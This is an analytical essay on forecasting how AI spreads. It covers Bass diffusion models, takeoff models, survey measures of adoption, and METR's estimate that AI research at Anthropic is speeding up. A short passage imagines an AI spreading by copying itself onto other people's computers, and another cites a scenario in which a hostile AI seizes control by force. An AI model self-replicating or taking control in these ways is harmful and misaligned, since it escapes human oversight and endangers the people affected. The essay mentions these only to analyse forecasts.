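Doubling p speeds adoption most at the start, when there are few users to copy, while doubling q has more effect later. Doubling both is the same as setting x to 2 throughout, which halves the time needed to reach any given level of adoption.

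In the last row, x changes over time. Adoption in the generalised model depends on the total effort so far, which is the area under x(t). At a constant effort of 1, half the adopters have joined after 6.5 years, so the total needed is 6.5. When effort doubles every year, it reaches that total in about 2.5 years, when effort is five and a half times its original level. Few sellers could sustain that growth by buying advertisements, but it is less obviously impossible for software that improves quickly and costs little to run.

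In all five cases adoption still levels off at the ceiling, M. The factor 1 − F shrinks to zero as potential adopters run out, and extra effort doesn't add anyone who isn't already counted in M. A forecaster who has the right M but underestimates the effort will therefore predict the final size of the market correctly but get the timing wrong.

Timing errors could still be large. Adoption reaches 10% after about 1.4 years with a doubled p, and at almost the same time with effort that doubles every year. The first curve then reaches 90% in year 9.6, and the second in year 3.2. Detailed early data might separate them, since their shapes differ a little, but the forecaster usually has to estimate M from the same data.

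### A rising ceiling

Lilien and colleagues mention extensions in which M varies with the price, with doubts about how well the product works, or with the size of the target market. For AI, the most important cause would probably be capability. If M changes, it is easier to count users directly. With N as the number of users, the equation becomes

dN/dt = (p + qN/M(t)) × (M(t) − N)

Suppose 50 million people would want the current version of an assistant, and 40 million of them already use it. At the average values of p and q, about 3.3 million people a year are joining, and the market looks nearly saturated. Then a new version appears that would be useful to 100 million people. The number of new users rises to almost 11 million a year because 60 million potential users now remain instead of 10 million, even though nobody has become easier to persuade.

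Someone who had fitted a Bass curve to the first version would have predicted a plateau. To avoid this mistake, the forecaster needs an equation for M(t) based on a view about what future systems will be able to do, because adoption data alone can't supply one.

Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, propose one way to calculate the ceiling for AI agents. They count a task as one that people will eventually hand over if the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

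benefit = R × v − (1 − R) × C − costs of time and friction

R is the probability that the agent succeeds, v the value of a success and C the cost of a failure. For example, a task might be worth $10 if done correctly, cost $40 to repair if done badly, and cost $1 to check. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time loses an average of $1 per task, so it isn't worth using. At 90%, it gains an average of $4. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore bring a whole category of work under the ceiling at once, especially where mistakes are expensive.

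Their model also allows people to stop using a product. Total use is the sum of a novelty component that fades and a useful component that grows, so it can fall for a while before it recovers. A Bass curve of cumulative adoption can't fall, which is a weakness for modeling chatbots, since people can abandon them as easily as they tried them.

Alpay and Alpay report a 12-week trial with 850 users in which the useful component grew about twice as fast when the system was deeply embedded in people's existing software as when it was used on its own. Much of their other testing uses artificial data, so the trial is weak evidence for the size of the effect. If the estimate is roughly right, an agent that could connect itself to a customer's software would speed up its own adoption without persuading anyone.

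In the threshold model, each firm adopts once its gain exceeds its cost, so installation work could also affect the ceiling. Suppose switching costs one firm $100,000 and the most it could gain is $80,000. That firm never adopts, however persuasive the seller. If the AI system does half the installation work and the cost falls to $50,000, the firm adopts once its gain exceeds that amount. A forecaster who put all of an AI system's influence into x(t) would miss such firms.

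Roman and Bertolotti show that a rising ceiling doesn't always produce smooth growth. In their network, a technology's ceiling never falls, and it rises while related technologies are ahead. When they add equations for supply, demand and investment, too much investment or too strong a link between technologies causes irregular booms and busts. The model is theoretical, and its variable can stand for performance, output or demand, so it doesn't predict how many people would be using AI during a bust. But it does give a reason not to assume that stronger feedback always means faster adoption.

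### Effort that grows with adoption

In the generalised Bass model, the seller chooses x(t) from outside the equation. For AI, x might depend on how many people have already adopted. Users bring in money and data, the developer spends them on a better system, and the better system attracts more users. The simplest version makes effort rise in a straight line with adoption:

x = 1 + kF

If k is 1, effort doubles between the first adopter and the last. With the average p and q, this shortens the time to half adoption only from 6.5 years to about 5.5, because effort is still low during the slow early years. If k is 9, effort rises tenfold, and the time to half adoption falls to about 3.0 years.

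This feedback is hard to see in early data. With k at 9, adoption reaches 10% after 1.7 years, the same as when q doubles. The feedback curve then takes two more years to reach 90%, while the doubled-q curve takes more than five. Multiplying out the brackets gives an adoption rate of p + (q + kp)F + kqF². While F is small, the squared term hardly matters, so the feedback looks like slightly stronger imitation.

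Adoption still can't pass the ceiling, M, in this version. It could pass M's original level if users also raised M, for instance because their money paid for research that made the system useful to more people. If each new user raised M by half a user, M would end up at twice its original level, and adoption would still follow an S-curve. If each new user raised M by one whole user, M would always stay the same distance above adoption, so adoption would never level off in the equation.

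The number of people is limited, so growth of that kind would have to come from AI agents that count as users, or from each person handing over more tasks to AI. Whether it is plausible depends partly on the returns to research, meaning how much AI software improves when research input doubles. The diffusion forecast depends more narrowly on whether feedback raises the ceiling as well as effort, because that can remove the plateau for as long as the feedback lasts, while raising effort alone only brings the plateau forward.

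### Spread without an adopter's decision

The equations so far describe people or firms that decide to adopt. Some cases that seem to lack a decision have a different decision-maker. When a software company switches on an AI feature for all its customers, the company is the adopter, and its customers may not notice. An AI agent that picks another AI service is also an adopter, and the Bass model could still describe a population of such agents, with values of p and q specific to them.

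The model breaks down when a technology spreads without anyone choosing it, as a system would if it copied itself onto other people's computers. Its growth might still follow an S-curve, since computer worms can spread quickly until they run out of vulnerable machines. But M would be the number of machines it could enter, and q would depend on how fast it found them. Even if the equations looked the same, the forecaster would be modeling infection, which depends on computer security instead of habits and budgets.

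Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which details his 2023 model of AI progress, describes a more extreme possibility in which regulations block almost all of AI's economic effects until a hostile AI system takes control from humanity by force. A diffusion curve would stay close to zero until then and give no warning. We don't yet have the evidence to estimate a rate for such a takeover, and representing it as a very large value of x makes little sense.

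### The limit set by steps that cannot be hurried

Even a much higher adoption rate only brings forward the decision to adopt. Integration comes afterwards and takes time of its own. If it takes T years, of which L years are fixed, and AI speeds up the rest by a factor s, the new total is

L + (T − L) / s

Suppose integration takes 10 years and 3 of those can't be hurried. Speeding up the other 7 years tenfold gives 3 + 0.7, or 3.7 years. Speeding them up a hundredfold gives 3.07 years, and no speed-up can bring the total below 3. Computer engineers call this arithmetic Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run when they can speed up only part of it.

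The first improvements in speed save the most time. Doubling the speed of the flexible work cuts the total from 10 years to 6.5, saving half of all the time that could ever be saved. An AI system therefore doesn't need to be superhuman at installation to make a large difference, and one that is superhuman may add surprisingly little.

Adding this delay to the Bass figures gives a rough comparison between persuasion and installation. If every firm starts integrating as soon as it decides and takes the same time, half the firms have finished after 16.5 years (6.5 + 10) at the average values. Doubling both p and q reduces this to 13.3 years. Speeding up the flexible work tenfold instead reduces it to 10.2 years, and doing both reduces it to 7.0. With these numbers, helping firms install the system saves more time than persuading them to buy it. The result would be different for a product that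 people can use on the day they sign up.

The two effects may also interact. If firms wait for a competitor to finish integrating before they copy it, faster integration also speeds up imitation, because firms see successful examples sooner.

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) distinguishes the *actual* delay before organisations use a system from the *necessary* delay, and suggests that better AI may reduce the actual delay towards the necessary one. The necessary delay is the limit L, but it is hard to know which steps belong in L. The months a patient must be observed after treatment are harder to shorten than the months a committee takes to meet, though a government could still decide to require a shorter observation period. A forecast therefore needs historical evidence for each step it treats as fixed.

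### What published models assume about adoption

Few researchers have built formal diffusion models for AI, and most of the models Roman and Bertolotti found apply older equations to new data. One study fitted the Bass model to AI patents, and another used an epidemic model to study more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. A study of an American university found that AI adoption was outpacing classical benchmarks by a factor of 2.34. A single university is weak evidence, and higher values of p and q could explain the result without any change to the Bass equation.

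The models in which AI can improve itself come from a different literature, which studies how quickly AI might go from doing some of the world's cognitive work to doing nearly all of it, a period known there as takeoff. These models represent the technology in great detail but include almost nothing about its adopters.

Davidson estimates the time between AI that could "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. His best guess is that the second kind of AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software) as the first. He then simulates how quickly developers would reach the second kind as AI takes over more of the research and the economy grows to pay for more chips. The median estimate is about three years.

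Adoption enters the definition mainly through the word "readily", which means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised it. The definition doesn't require them to do so. The simulation also leaves out any delay between developing a system and deploying it. Davidson acknowledges this and distinguishes the takeoff of capabilities, which is mostly what he models, from the takeoff of AI's impact.

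Leaving out the adoption delay also affects the model's forecast of capabilities. In the model, extra output from early AI helps pay for the chips that train later AI, so slow adoption would postpone the later systems. Davidson expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production, where companies face fewer regulations and no distrustful customers. After allowing for delays and other limitations, he kept a median of three years for takeoff but gave a one-in-five chance that it would last more than ten. In the simulations, one in five takeoffs lasted more than 7.6 years.

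Delays could also make AI's impact more sudden. Suppose AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work arrives this year and takes eight years to come into use. AI that can do all of it arrives three years later but takes only six years, because it does more of the installation itself. Their effects then arrive one year apart instead of three. Slow adoption of today's systems could therefore be followed by rapid change, if the delay shrinks as systems improve.

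Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy from a research group that tracks AI progress, goes further and has no individual adopters. A single imaginary planner chooses all investment so as to maximise people's consumption over time. As effective compute C grows, the share of tasks that AI can do follows a fixed rule. Between a starting threshold C₀ and the level T at which AI can do everything, the share is

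f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) / log(T/C₀)

where f₀ is the share automated at the outset. In Epoch AI's default settings, C₀ is roughly 10^30.5 computer operations and T is 10^36.5. Each tenfold increase in compute between them therefore opens about another sixth of the remaining tasks to AI. The planner puts AI to work on a task once the benefits exceed the costs. No hospital has to approve the system, and no manager has to be convinced that it works.

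Most of the friction in GATE concerns production. Building chips quickly is very expensive, and tasks that only people can do limit total output. An optional setting makes investors unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do, which affects how much they invest but not whether anyone uses the result. Another setting stops workers from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. Epoch AI left regulation for later versions, and because the model has no competing firms, it can't show a company holding back a system or rushing it out.

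With the default settings, the planner immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and advises against reading the model's results as precise predictions. It attributes the problem partly to the assumption that AI without a body can replace human labour in every task. The model also has no cautious adopters, which probably contributes, since investors would hesitate to spend that much if they expected customers to take ten years to use what they built.

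The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE, raised a related problem. The model uses a single constant for how much AI and human work depend on each other, but that relationship is likely to change as AI improves. A system that begins by helping experienced staff might later supervise them, and different work would then hold back adoption.

The researchers who answered a 2023 survey of AI experts are at the other extreme. Sarma and colleagues report a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment. This 69-year gap is hard to reconcile with a model that allows organisations one year. It isn't a clean estimate of the adoption delay, because the questions defined their targets differently, and changes in wording alone moved answers by ten to fifteen years. But it shows how much a long-range forecast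 can depend on deployment, which the takeoff models mostly leave out.

A forecaster could add a delay to either model by hand, but the result would depend heavily on which delay they chose. Epoch AI notes a similar danger with GATE, where a modeller who keeps adding bottlenecks may at some point be forcing the outcome they wanted. A delay based on factory electrification would postpone the effects of AI by decades, while one based on the growth of chatbots would barely postpone them. To choose between them, the forecaster needs to know how many people and firms use AI regularly, and how many have reorganised their work around it.

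## Measuring how far AI has spread

Survey estimates of the share of American firms using AI around the end of 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%. Both figures come from competent researchers, who asked different people different questions. Anyone fitting a diffusion curve to AI therefore has to decide what to count. People can have access to AI without using it, or use it every week for only a few minutes, and a firm can pay for thousands of accounts without changing how anyone works.

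### Access and number of users

Access is the easiest measure of AI's spread, but the least informative. An AI company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability almost at once, but many of them will ignore it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Nearly a year after OpenAI added them to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using one on any given day. Use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically. At least part of the obstacle had been that users had to choose the model themselves.

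Counts of users are more informative. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people in a national survey were using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for work in November 2025, and that growth was fastest in the most recent quarter. Both camps have argued over an earlier result from the same survey, that 40% of American adults were using generative AI for any purpose in August 2024. Use at work alone has since reached about that level. But a person who asks one question a week counts the same in these percentages as a person who works with AI all day.

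### ChatGPT's first two months

The best-known user count is the 100 million that ChatGPT reached about two months after its launch in November 2022. A widely shared chart compares this with the much slower growth of Netflix, Spotify, Facebook and others, and people often cite the chart as proof that AI spreads faster than any earlier technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the chart misleading, partly because of the services it includes. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter are of little use until other people join, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. The chart also omits Pokémon Go and Threads, which grew as fast as ChatGPT or faster. Threads later proved somewhat disappointing, so a fast start doesn't guarantee lasting use.

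They also argue that most users in the first two months were curious people responding to publicity. By their account, ChatGPT had only 200 million users a year later. Growth therefore fell from about 50 million new users a month to about 8 million. In the Bass model, the early surge looks like a high p, the tendency to adopt regardless of what others do, and we can learn little about imitation from it. Two months is also too short for anyone to have reorganised their work.

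I think the last objection rules out using the chart as evidence of integration. The slowdown is weaker evidence, because growth later picked up again. A forecaster could have mistaken the slowdown at 200 million users for an approaching ceiling, but in October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

There is better evidence that people have been quick to *start* using AI. The 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults were using it within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers had reached 20% after three years. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) add in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer was expensive and that the comparison ignores hours of use. The objection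 about hours is more serious, because AI's low price helps explain why people started using it quickly but doesn't change the fact that they did.

### Hours of use

In 2024, 40% of adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about 25% more productive (3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%). The estimated gain for the whole economy is small because people used AI for so little of their work time.

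For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. That is just under 4% of a 40-hour week, slightly above the top of the 2024 range. Executives aren't typical workers, so this is only a rough update.

The AI Futures Project disputes that hours of use are the right measure. It points out that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that a government official could base a major policy on a single session with a chatbot.

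AI agents create a further problem, because a person can spend less time using AI while handing more work to it. In June 2026, Anthropic compared how people produced blog posts and articles with its Claude models. The median conversation in its chat and office products took 13 rounds, while the median session in Claude Code, its agent for programming and similar work, contained a single human prompt. A survey of hours would record the Claude Code user as the lighter user. Human hours were a reasonable measure of AI use in 2024, but they will probably understate it more and more.

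### The share of firms that use AI

The figures for firms vary even more than those for people. The low figure comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses of all sizes. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* gives a version of the Census figure weighted by employment. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a corporate card company. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* gives results by country from the survey by Yotzov and colleagues.

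| What the figure counts | Share | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US firms that use AI in any business function (Census) | 18% | End of 2025 |
| US firms that use AI, weighted by number of employees (Census) | 32% | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Businesses that pay for an AI product or service (Ramp) | More than half | September 2026 |
| Firms in four countries whose executives report using AI | 69% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
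| US firms whose executives report using AI | 78% | November 2025 to January 2026 |

Weighting explains part of the gap between the estimates. The 18% figure counts a family restaurant as much as a national bank, and large firms are more likely to use AI. Weighting by employment raises the figure only to 32%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from who answers and what they count as use. An executive who knows that one team has tried a chatbot can truthfully report that the firm uses AI. TechInformed lists further reasons from the Fed's analysis, including that respondents may want to look up to date. Ramp's customers also aren't a random sample of businesses.

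The Census Bureau also changed its survey question in November 2025, so its earlier and later figures are not directly comparable. The Bureau had asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the figure became 18%. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to nearly double because of the change in wording. Adoption did grow within the old series, by 68% in the year to September 2025, a pace that would double it in about 16 months. The newer series seems to have risen more slowly, since Quartz reported a figure of 20% in July 2026.

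### Professionals who use AI without their employer

Official figures for firms could miss a lot of AI use if employees turn to it on their own. The AI Futures Project based this argument on studies of lawyers and doctors, including one in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures mix very different activities. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. In 2024, only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The 12% and the 76% can't both be the share of doctors in general who consult a chatbot about a patient. The difference presumably comes from the samples and the questions, and neither figure measures use of the models of late 2026.

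FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve Board Tracks U.S. AI Adoption Rates* reports newer data for whole industries. In professional services, 33% of firms use AI, compared with 62% of workers. In finance, the figures are 30% and 63%. If the third of firms that have adopted AI are the largest ones, they could easily employ 62% of the workers, so these figures don't show that half the users in these industries work around their employers.

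The national figures allow a better estimate. About 41% of people use generative AI for work, while firms that report using AI employ about 32% of workers. Even if everyone at those firms used it, another 9% of workers would have to be using it at firms that report no use. The true number could be much higher, since some employees of adopting firms don't use AI. This minimum is rough because it assumes that the two surveys cover comparable workers and define AI the same way, but it suggests that use outside official channels is common.

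Some of the clearest gains still come through institutions. In November 2026, the head of Providence, a large American health system, said that tools for transcribing appointments were saving some physicians two to four hours of paperwork a day. Brown (2026) reports this in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*, along with one doctor's description of the tools as "life-changing". Transcription is the kind of mundane use that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. They were right that much medical AI use is low in risk, but even a low-risk use can greatly change a doctor's work if it saves several hours a day.

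### Depth of use within firms

The most careful official overview so far is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by staff economists at the US Federal Reserve, who did most of their analysis in June 2026. They find that adoption is growing rapidly among both consumers and firms, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They consider AI a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. They think it will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the adjustment in the labour market is still to come.

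AI use may be shallow, but it extends beyond programmers and consultants. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked a representative sample of American workers which tasks they used it for. They found use across many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers had adopted it. Scores that predict which jobs AI could help with explained only some of the differences in adoption.

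People doing nearly identical work adopt AI at different times, so its abilities aren't the only limit on adoption. Differences among adopters still matter, as older diffusion models assume. The survey can't show whether the holdouts lack information, as in an epidemic model, or face higher costs, as in a threshold model.

Economists gave Fed chairman Kevin Warsh a similar account at a conference on 16 November 2026. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) quotes the phrase "wide but shallow". The phrase is probably more a summary of existing surveys than a new finding, because the panellists listed in the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) include Nicholas Bloom, who also worked on the survey by Yotzov and colleagues.

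Executives at the same conference described much deeper use. Max Levchin of the lending company Affirm said that AI had made its engineers five times more productive and cut the cost of new features by 80%. The two figures are equivalent, since an engineer who builds five features in the time one used to take cuts the cost of each by 80%. Brown also reports that start-ups are more willing than established companies to let AI develop products and fix bugs on its own.

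Anthropic is an even more extreme case. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Output per person rose in programming, sales and contract processing. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so human attention had become the bottleneck. Anthropic sells these agents and employs people who are unusually good at using them, so it is a poor guide to the average firm. But it shows how far use can go with current systems when an organisation has few reasons to hold back.

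### Differences between places

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks where people use Claude. Appel and colleagues divide each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use. In 2025, Singapore scored about 4.6 and Nigeria 0.2, so use per working-age person was about 23 times as high in Singapore. Scores rise strongly with national income.

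Within the United States, use has been evening out, but more slowly than Anthropic first expected. In January, Anthropic (2026) estimated that use per person would be equal across the states in two to five years. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the company later revised the estimate to five to nine years. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), the ten states with the highest use accounted for 38% of the total, down from 40%. The gap between countries grew over the same period, with the top 20 countries' share of use, adjusted for population, rising from 45% to 48%.

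The estimate for the states roughly doubled between one report and the next, so neither version deserves much confidence. The data also cover only one company's products, so a country where people prefer a rival chatbot will look like a slow adopter. Still, the pattern is evidence against the idea that a technology available over the internet must spread evenly. Places can get the software at the same time and still differ in the money, skills and office jobs that make it useful.

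### Spending

Payments are harder to exaggerate than survey answers. In the Ramp data, many businesses now pay for AI, but a single subscription is enough for a business to be counted. RIETI, a Japanese research institute, describes a survey of American executives that found low AI spending per employee. Subscriptions, services and similar purchases made up 65% of AI spending in smaller firms and 54% in those with more than 500 employees. A firm rebuilding its work around AI would probably spend more on training, internal software and reorganisation.

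Investment in data centres is a poor substitute for these figures. Carollo and colleagues attribute the boom to both current and expected future demand, so investment partly reflects what investors believe about diffusion. The boom has still raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to add to overall inflation. Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (June 2026) reported that some officials saw clearer evidence of the extra demand from the boom than of widespread productivity gains.

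Spending data also leave out free chatbots and models that firms download and run themselves. The gap from downloaded models is small for now, since fewer than 6% of businesses in the Ramp data use platforms associated with them. It could grow quickly if firms switch to cheaper systems, and total spending might then fall while use rises.

### Productivity

Productivity is the most important measure for economic forecasts and the hardest to connect to AI. Quartz reported in July 2026 that American labour productivity had recently grown by about 2% a year, faster than its pre-pandemic average and faster than in advanced European economies.

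Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on overall productivity growth has been small so far, and that the causes of the recent improvement probably predate the spread of generative AI. Effects on employment also look small and somewhat mixed, with some signs of change among early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. Imas reads the data more favourably in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the official figures, he wrote that they showed signs of gains from AI. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis three months later and still found only a small effect.

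Firms' own reports don't resolve the disagreement. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) notes that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, whom they have reason to impress. In the anonymous survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found positive effects among American firms, but the measured gains were smaller than executives perceived.

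Executives in the four-country survey expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the following three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. Even if they are right, national statistics may not show the gain clearly, because productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next for other reasons. Unmeasured investment, which causes the productivity J-curve, could also hide a gain of that size completely.

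### What adoption data can settle

The data on today's systems are good enough to show that AI is no longer a niche product but has not transformed the typical firm. About two in five people use it for work. Use in the typical firm remains light, though, and most executives see no effect on output.

A forecast for the next few years depends heavily on which of these measures the forecaster extends. If nearly everyone will eventually use AI at work, 41% is close to the steepest part of an S-curve, and growth in the number of users should soon begin to slow. If the curve instead tracks the share of work done with AI, about 4% is near the bottom, and the fastest growth is still ahead. Both readings fit the same survey results, and under the second, growth would speed up without any change in how adoption works.

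The adoption of more capable systems is even harder to forecast, because shallow use of current ones is consistent with both sides of the diffusion crux. The main limits may lie outside the AI systems, or current systems may need so much checking and preparation that deeper use isn't worth the effort. Either explanation could account for why Anthropic's employees can't keep up with their agents' output. Their attention will remain a limit if people must review the work whatever its quality, but better agents will loosen that limit if people review it because the agents still make mistakes.

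More surveys of the same kind won't distinguish between these explanations. Average adoption rates combine firms using the newest agents with firms that have just bought their first chatbot subscription, so they can't show whether each generation of models takes less human work to put to use than the last.

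## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Research acceleration is how many times faster AI progresses with AI assistance than it would without it. Researchers can't observe the pace without assistance, because no leading laboratory still develops models that way. Instead, they compare a laboratory's recent progress with its earlier progress and judge how much of the difference AI caused. Both steps involve guesswork, and the figures laboratories publish most often, such as the share of their code that AI writes, don't help much with either.

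The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was now responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

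### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but neither requested nor received access to the models.

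To measure progress over several years, METR needed more than a single benchmark, because once models answer nearly every question correctly, a better model can't score much higher. Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index to address this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic has its own version, called AECI, and METR compared how fast Anthropic's AECI scores rose before and after October 2025.

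| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

In the main analysis, one year brought almost two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The 95% interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models and the construction of the scale, which matter at least as much. Points on such an index have no natural size, unlike seconds or dollars. Analysts have to assume how task difficulty is distributed, and a different assumption can stretch the top of the scale and make recent progress look faster. Brinsa reports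 that most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well.

The lower estimate of 1.4 is also hard to interpret. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

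The unreleased models help distinguish a lasting change in the rate of progress from a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was a one-off leap and that progress then returned to its old rate. The internal models make that argument harder to defend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The distinction matters for forecasting because a single jump brings every later model forward by the same number of months, while a faster rate brings them forward by more each year.

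The published analysis alone makes some acceleration likely, but doesn't show whether the factor is nearer 1.3 or 2. Most of the METR team favoured the higher figure, partly because of evidence they can't publish. According to Bot Mutiny, this includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is plausible, but it means the company being assessed chose which evidence the public would see. Publishing everything might not settle the question, since METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

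Anthropic's estimates had been close to METR's. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that one of its leading indicators implied 1.97 by METR's calculation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

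Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that to meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's November share-offering documents said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. There is some room for disagreement because METR's factor of two compares recent progress with a 19-month period that may include a slow stretch, and progress could be twice that rate without being twice the *fastest* earlier rate.

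### How much of the increase AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, which rules out faster compute growth as an explanation. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the largest factor.

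Research acceleration is the current pace of progress divided by what the pace would be without AI, so it can be less than 2 even when the pace has doubled. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would now be 1.2. Research acceleration is then 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7.

AI's share could be lower still. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that laboratories use computing power for experiments as well as for training their main models. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the laboratory has a strong reason to buy more computing power for the tests. Tadepalli uses a model in which

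software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI doubles effective labour and the laboratory doubles its research compute to keep up. Progress then doubles, because labour multiplies it by 1.46 and compute by 1.37. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes about 44% to AI, and research acceleration falls from 1.7 to about 1.3.

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. Chips are scarce, and any that Anthropic uses for experiments can't serve customers, so it may have expanded research compute by less than the model assumes. In that case, AI would account for more of the speedup.

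How to divide the speedup between AI and extra compute also depends on the question. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, someone asking what would have happened without AI should attribute the whole speedup to AI, since Anthropic might not have bought the compute otherwise. A government considering a limit on research compute needs to count the two effects separately, because the limit would remove the gain from extra compute but not the gain from AI.

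### Anthropic's data on code and research judgement

Before METR's assessment, most of the public evidence came from the laboratories. The fullest account, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reports that as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

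In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse response options. In that survey, Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

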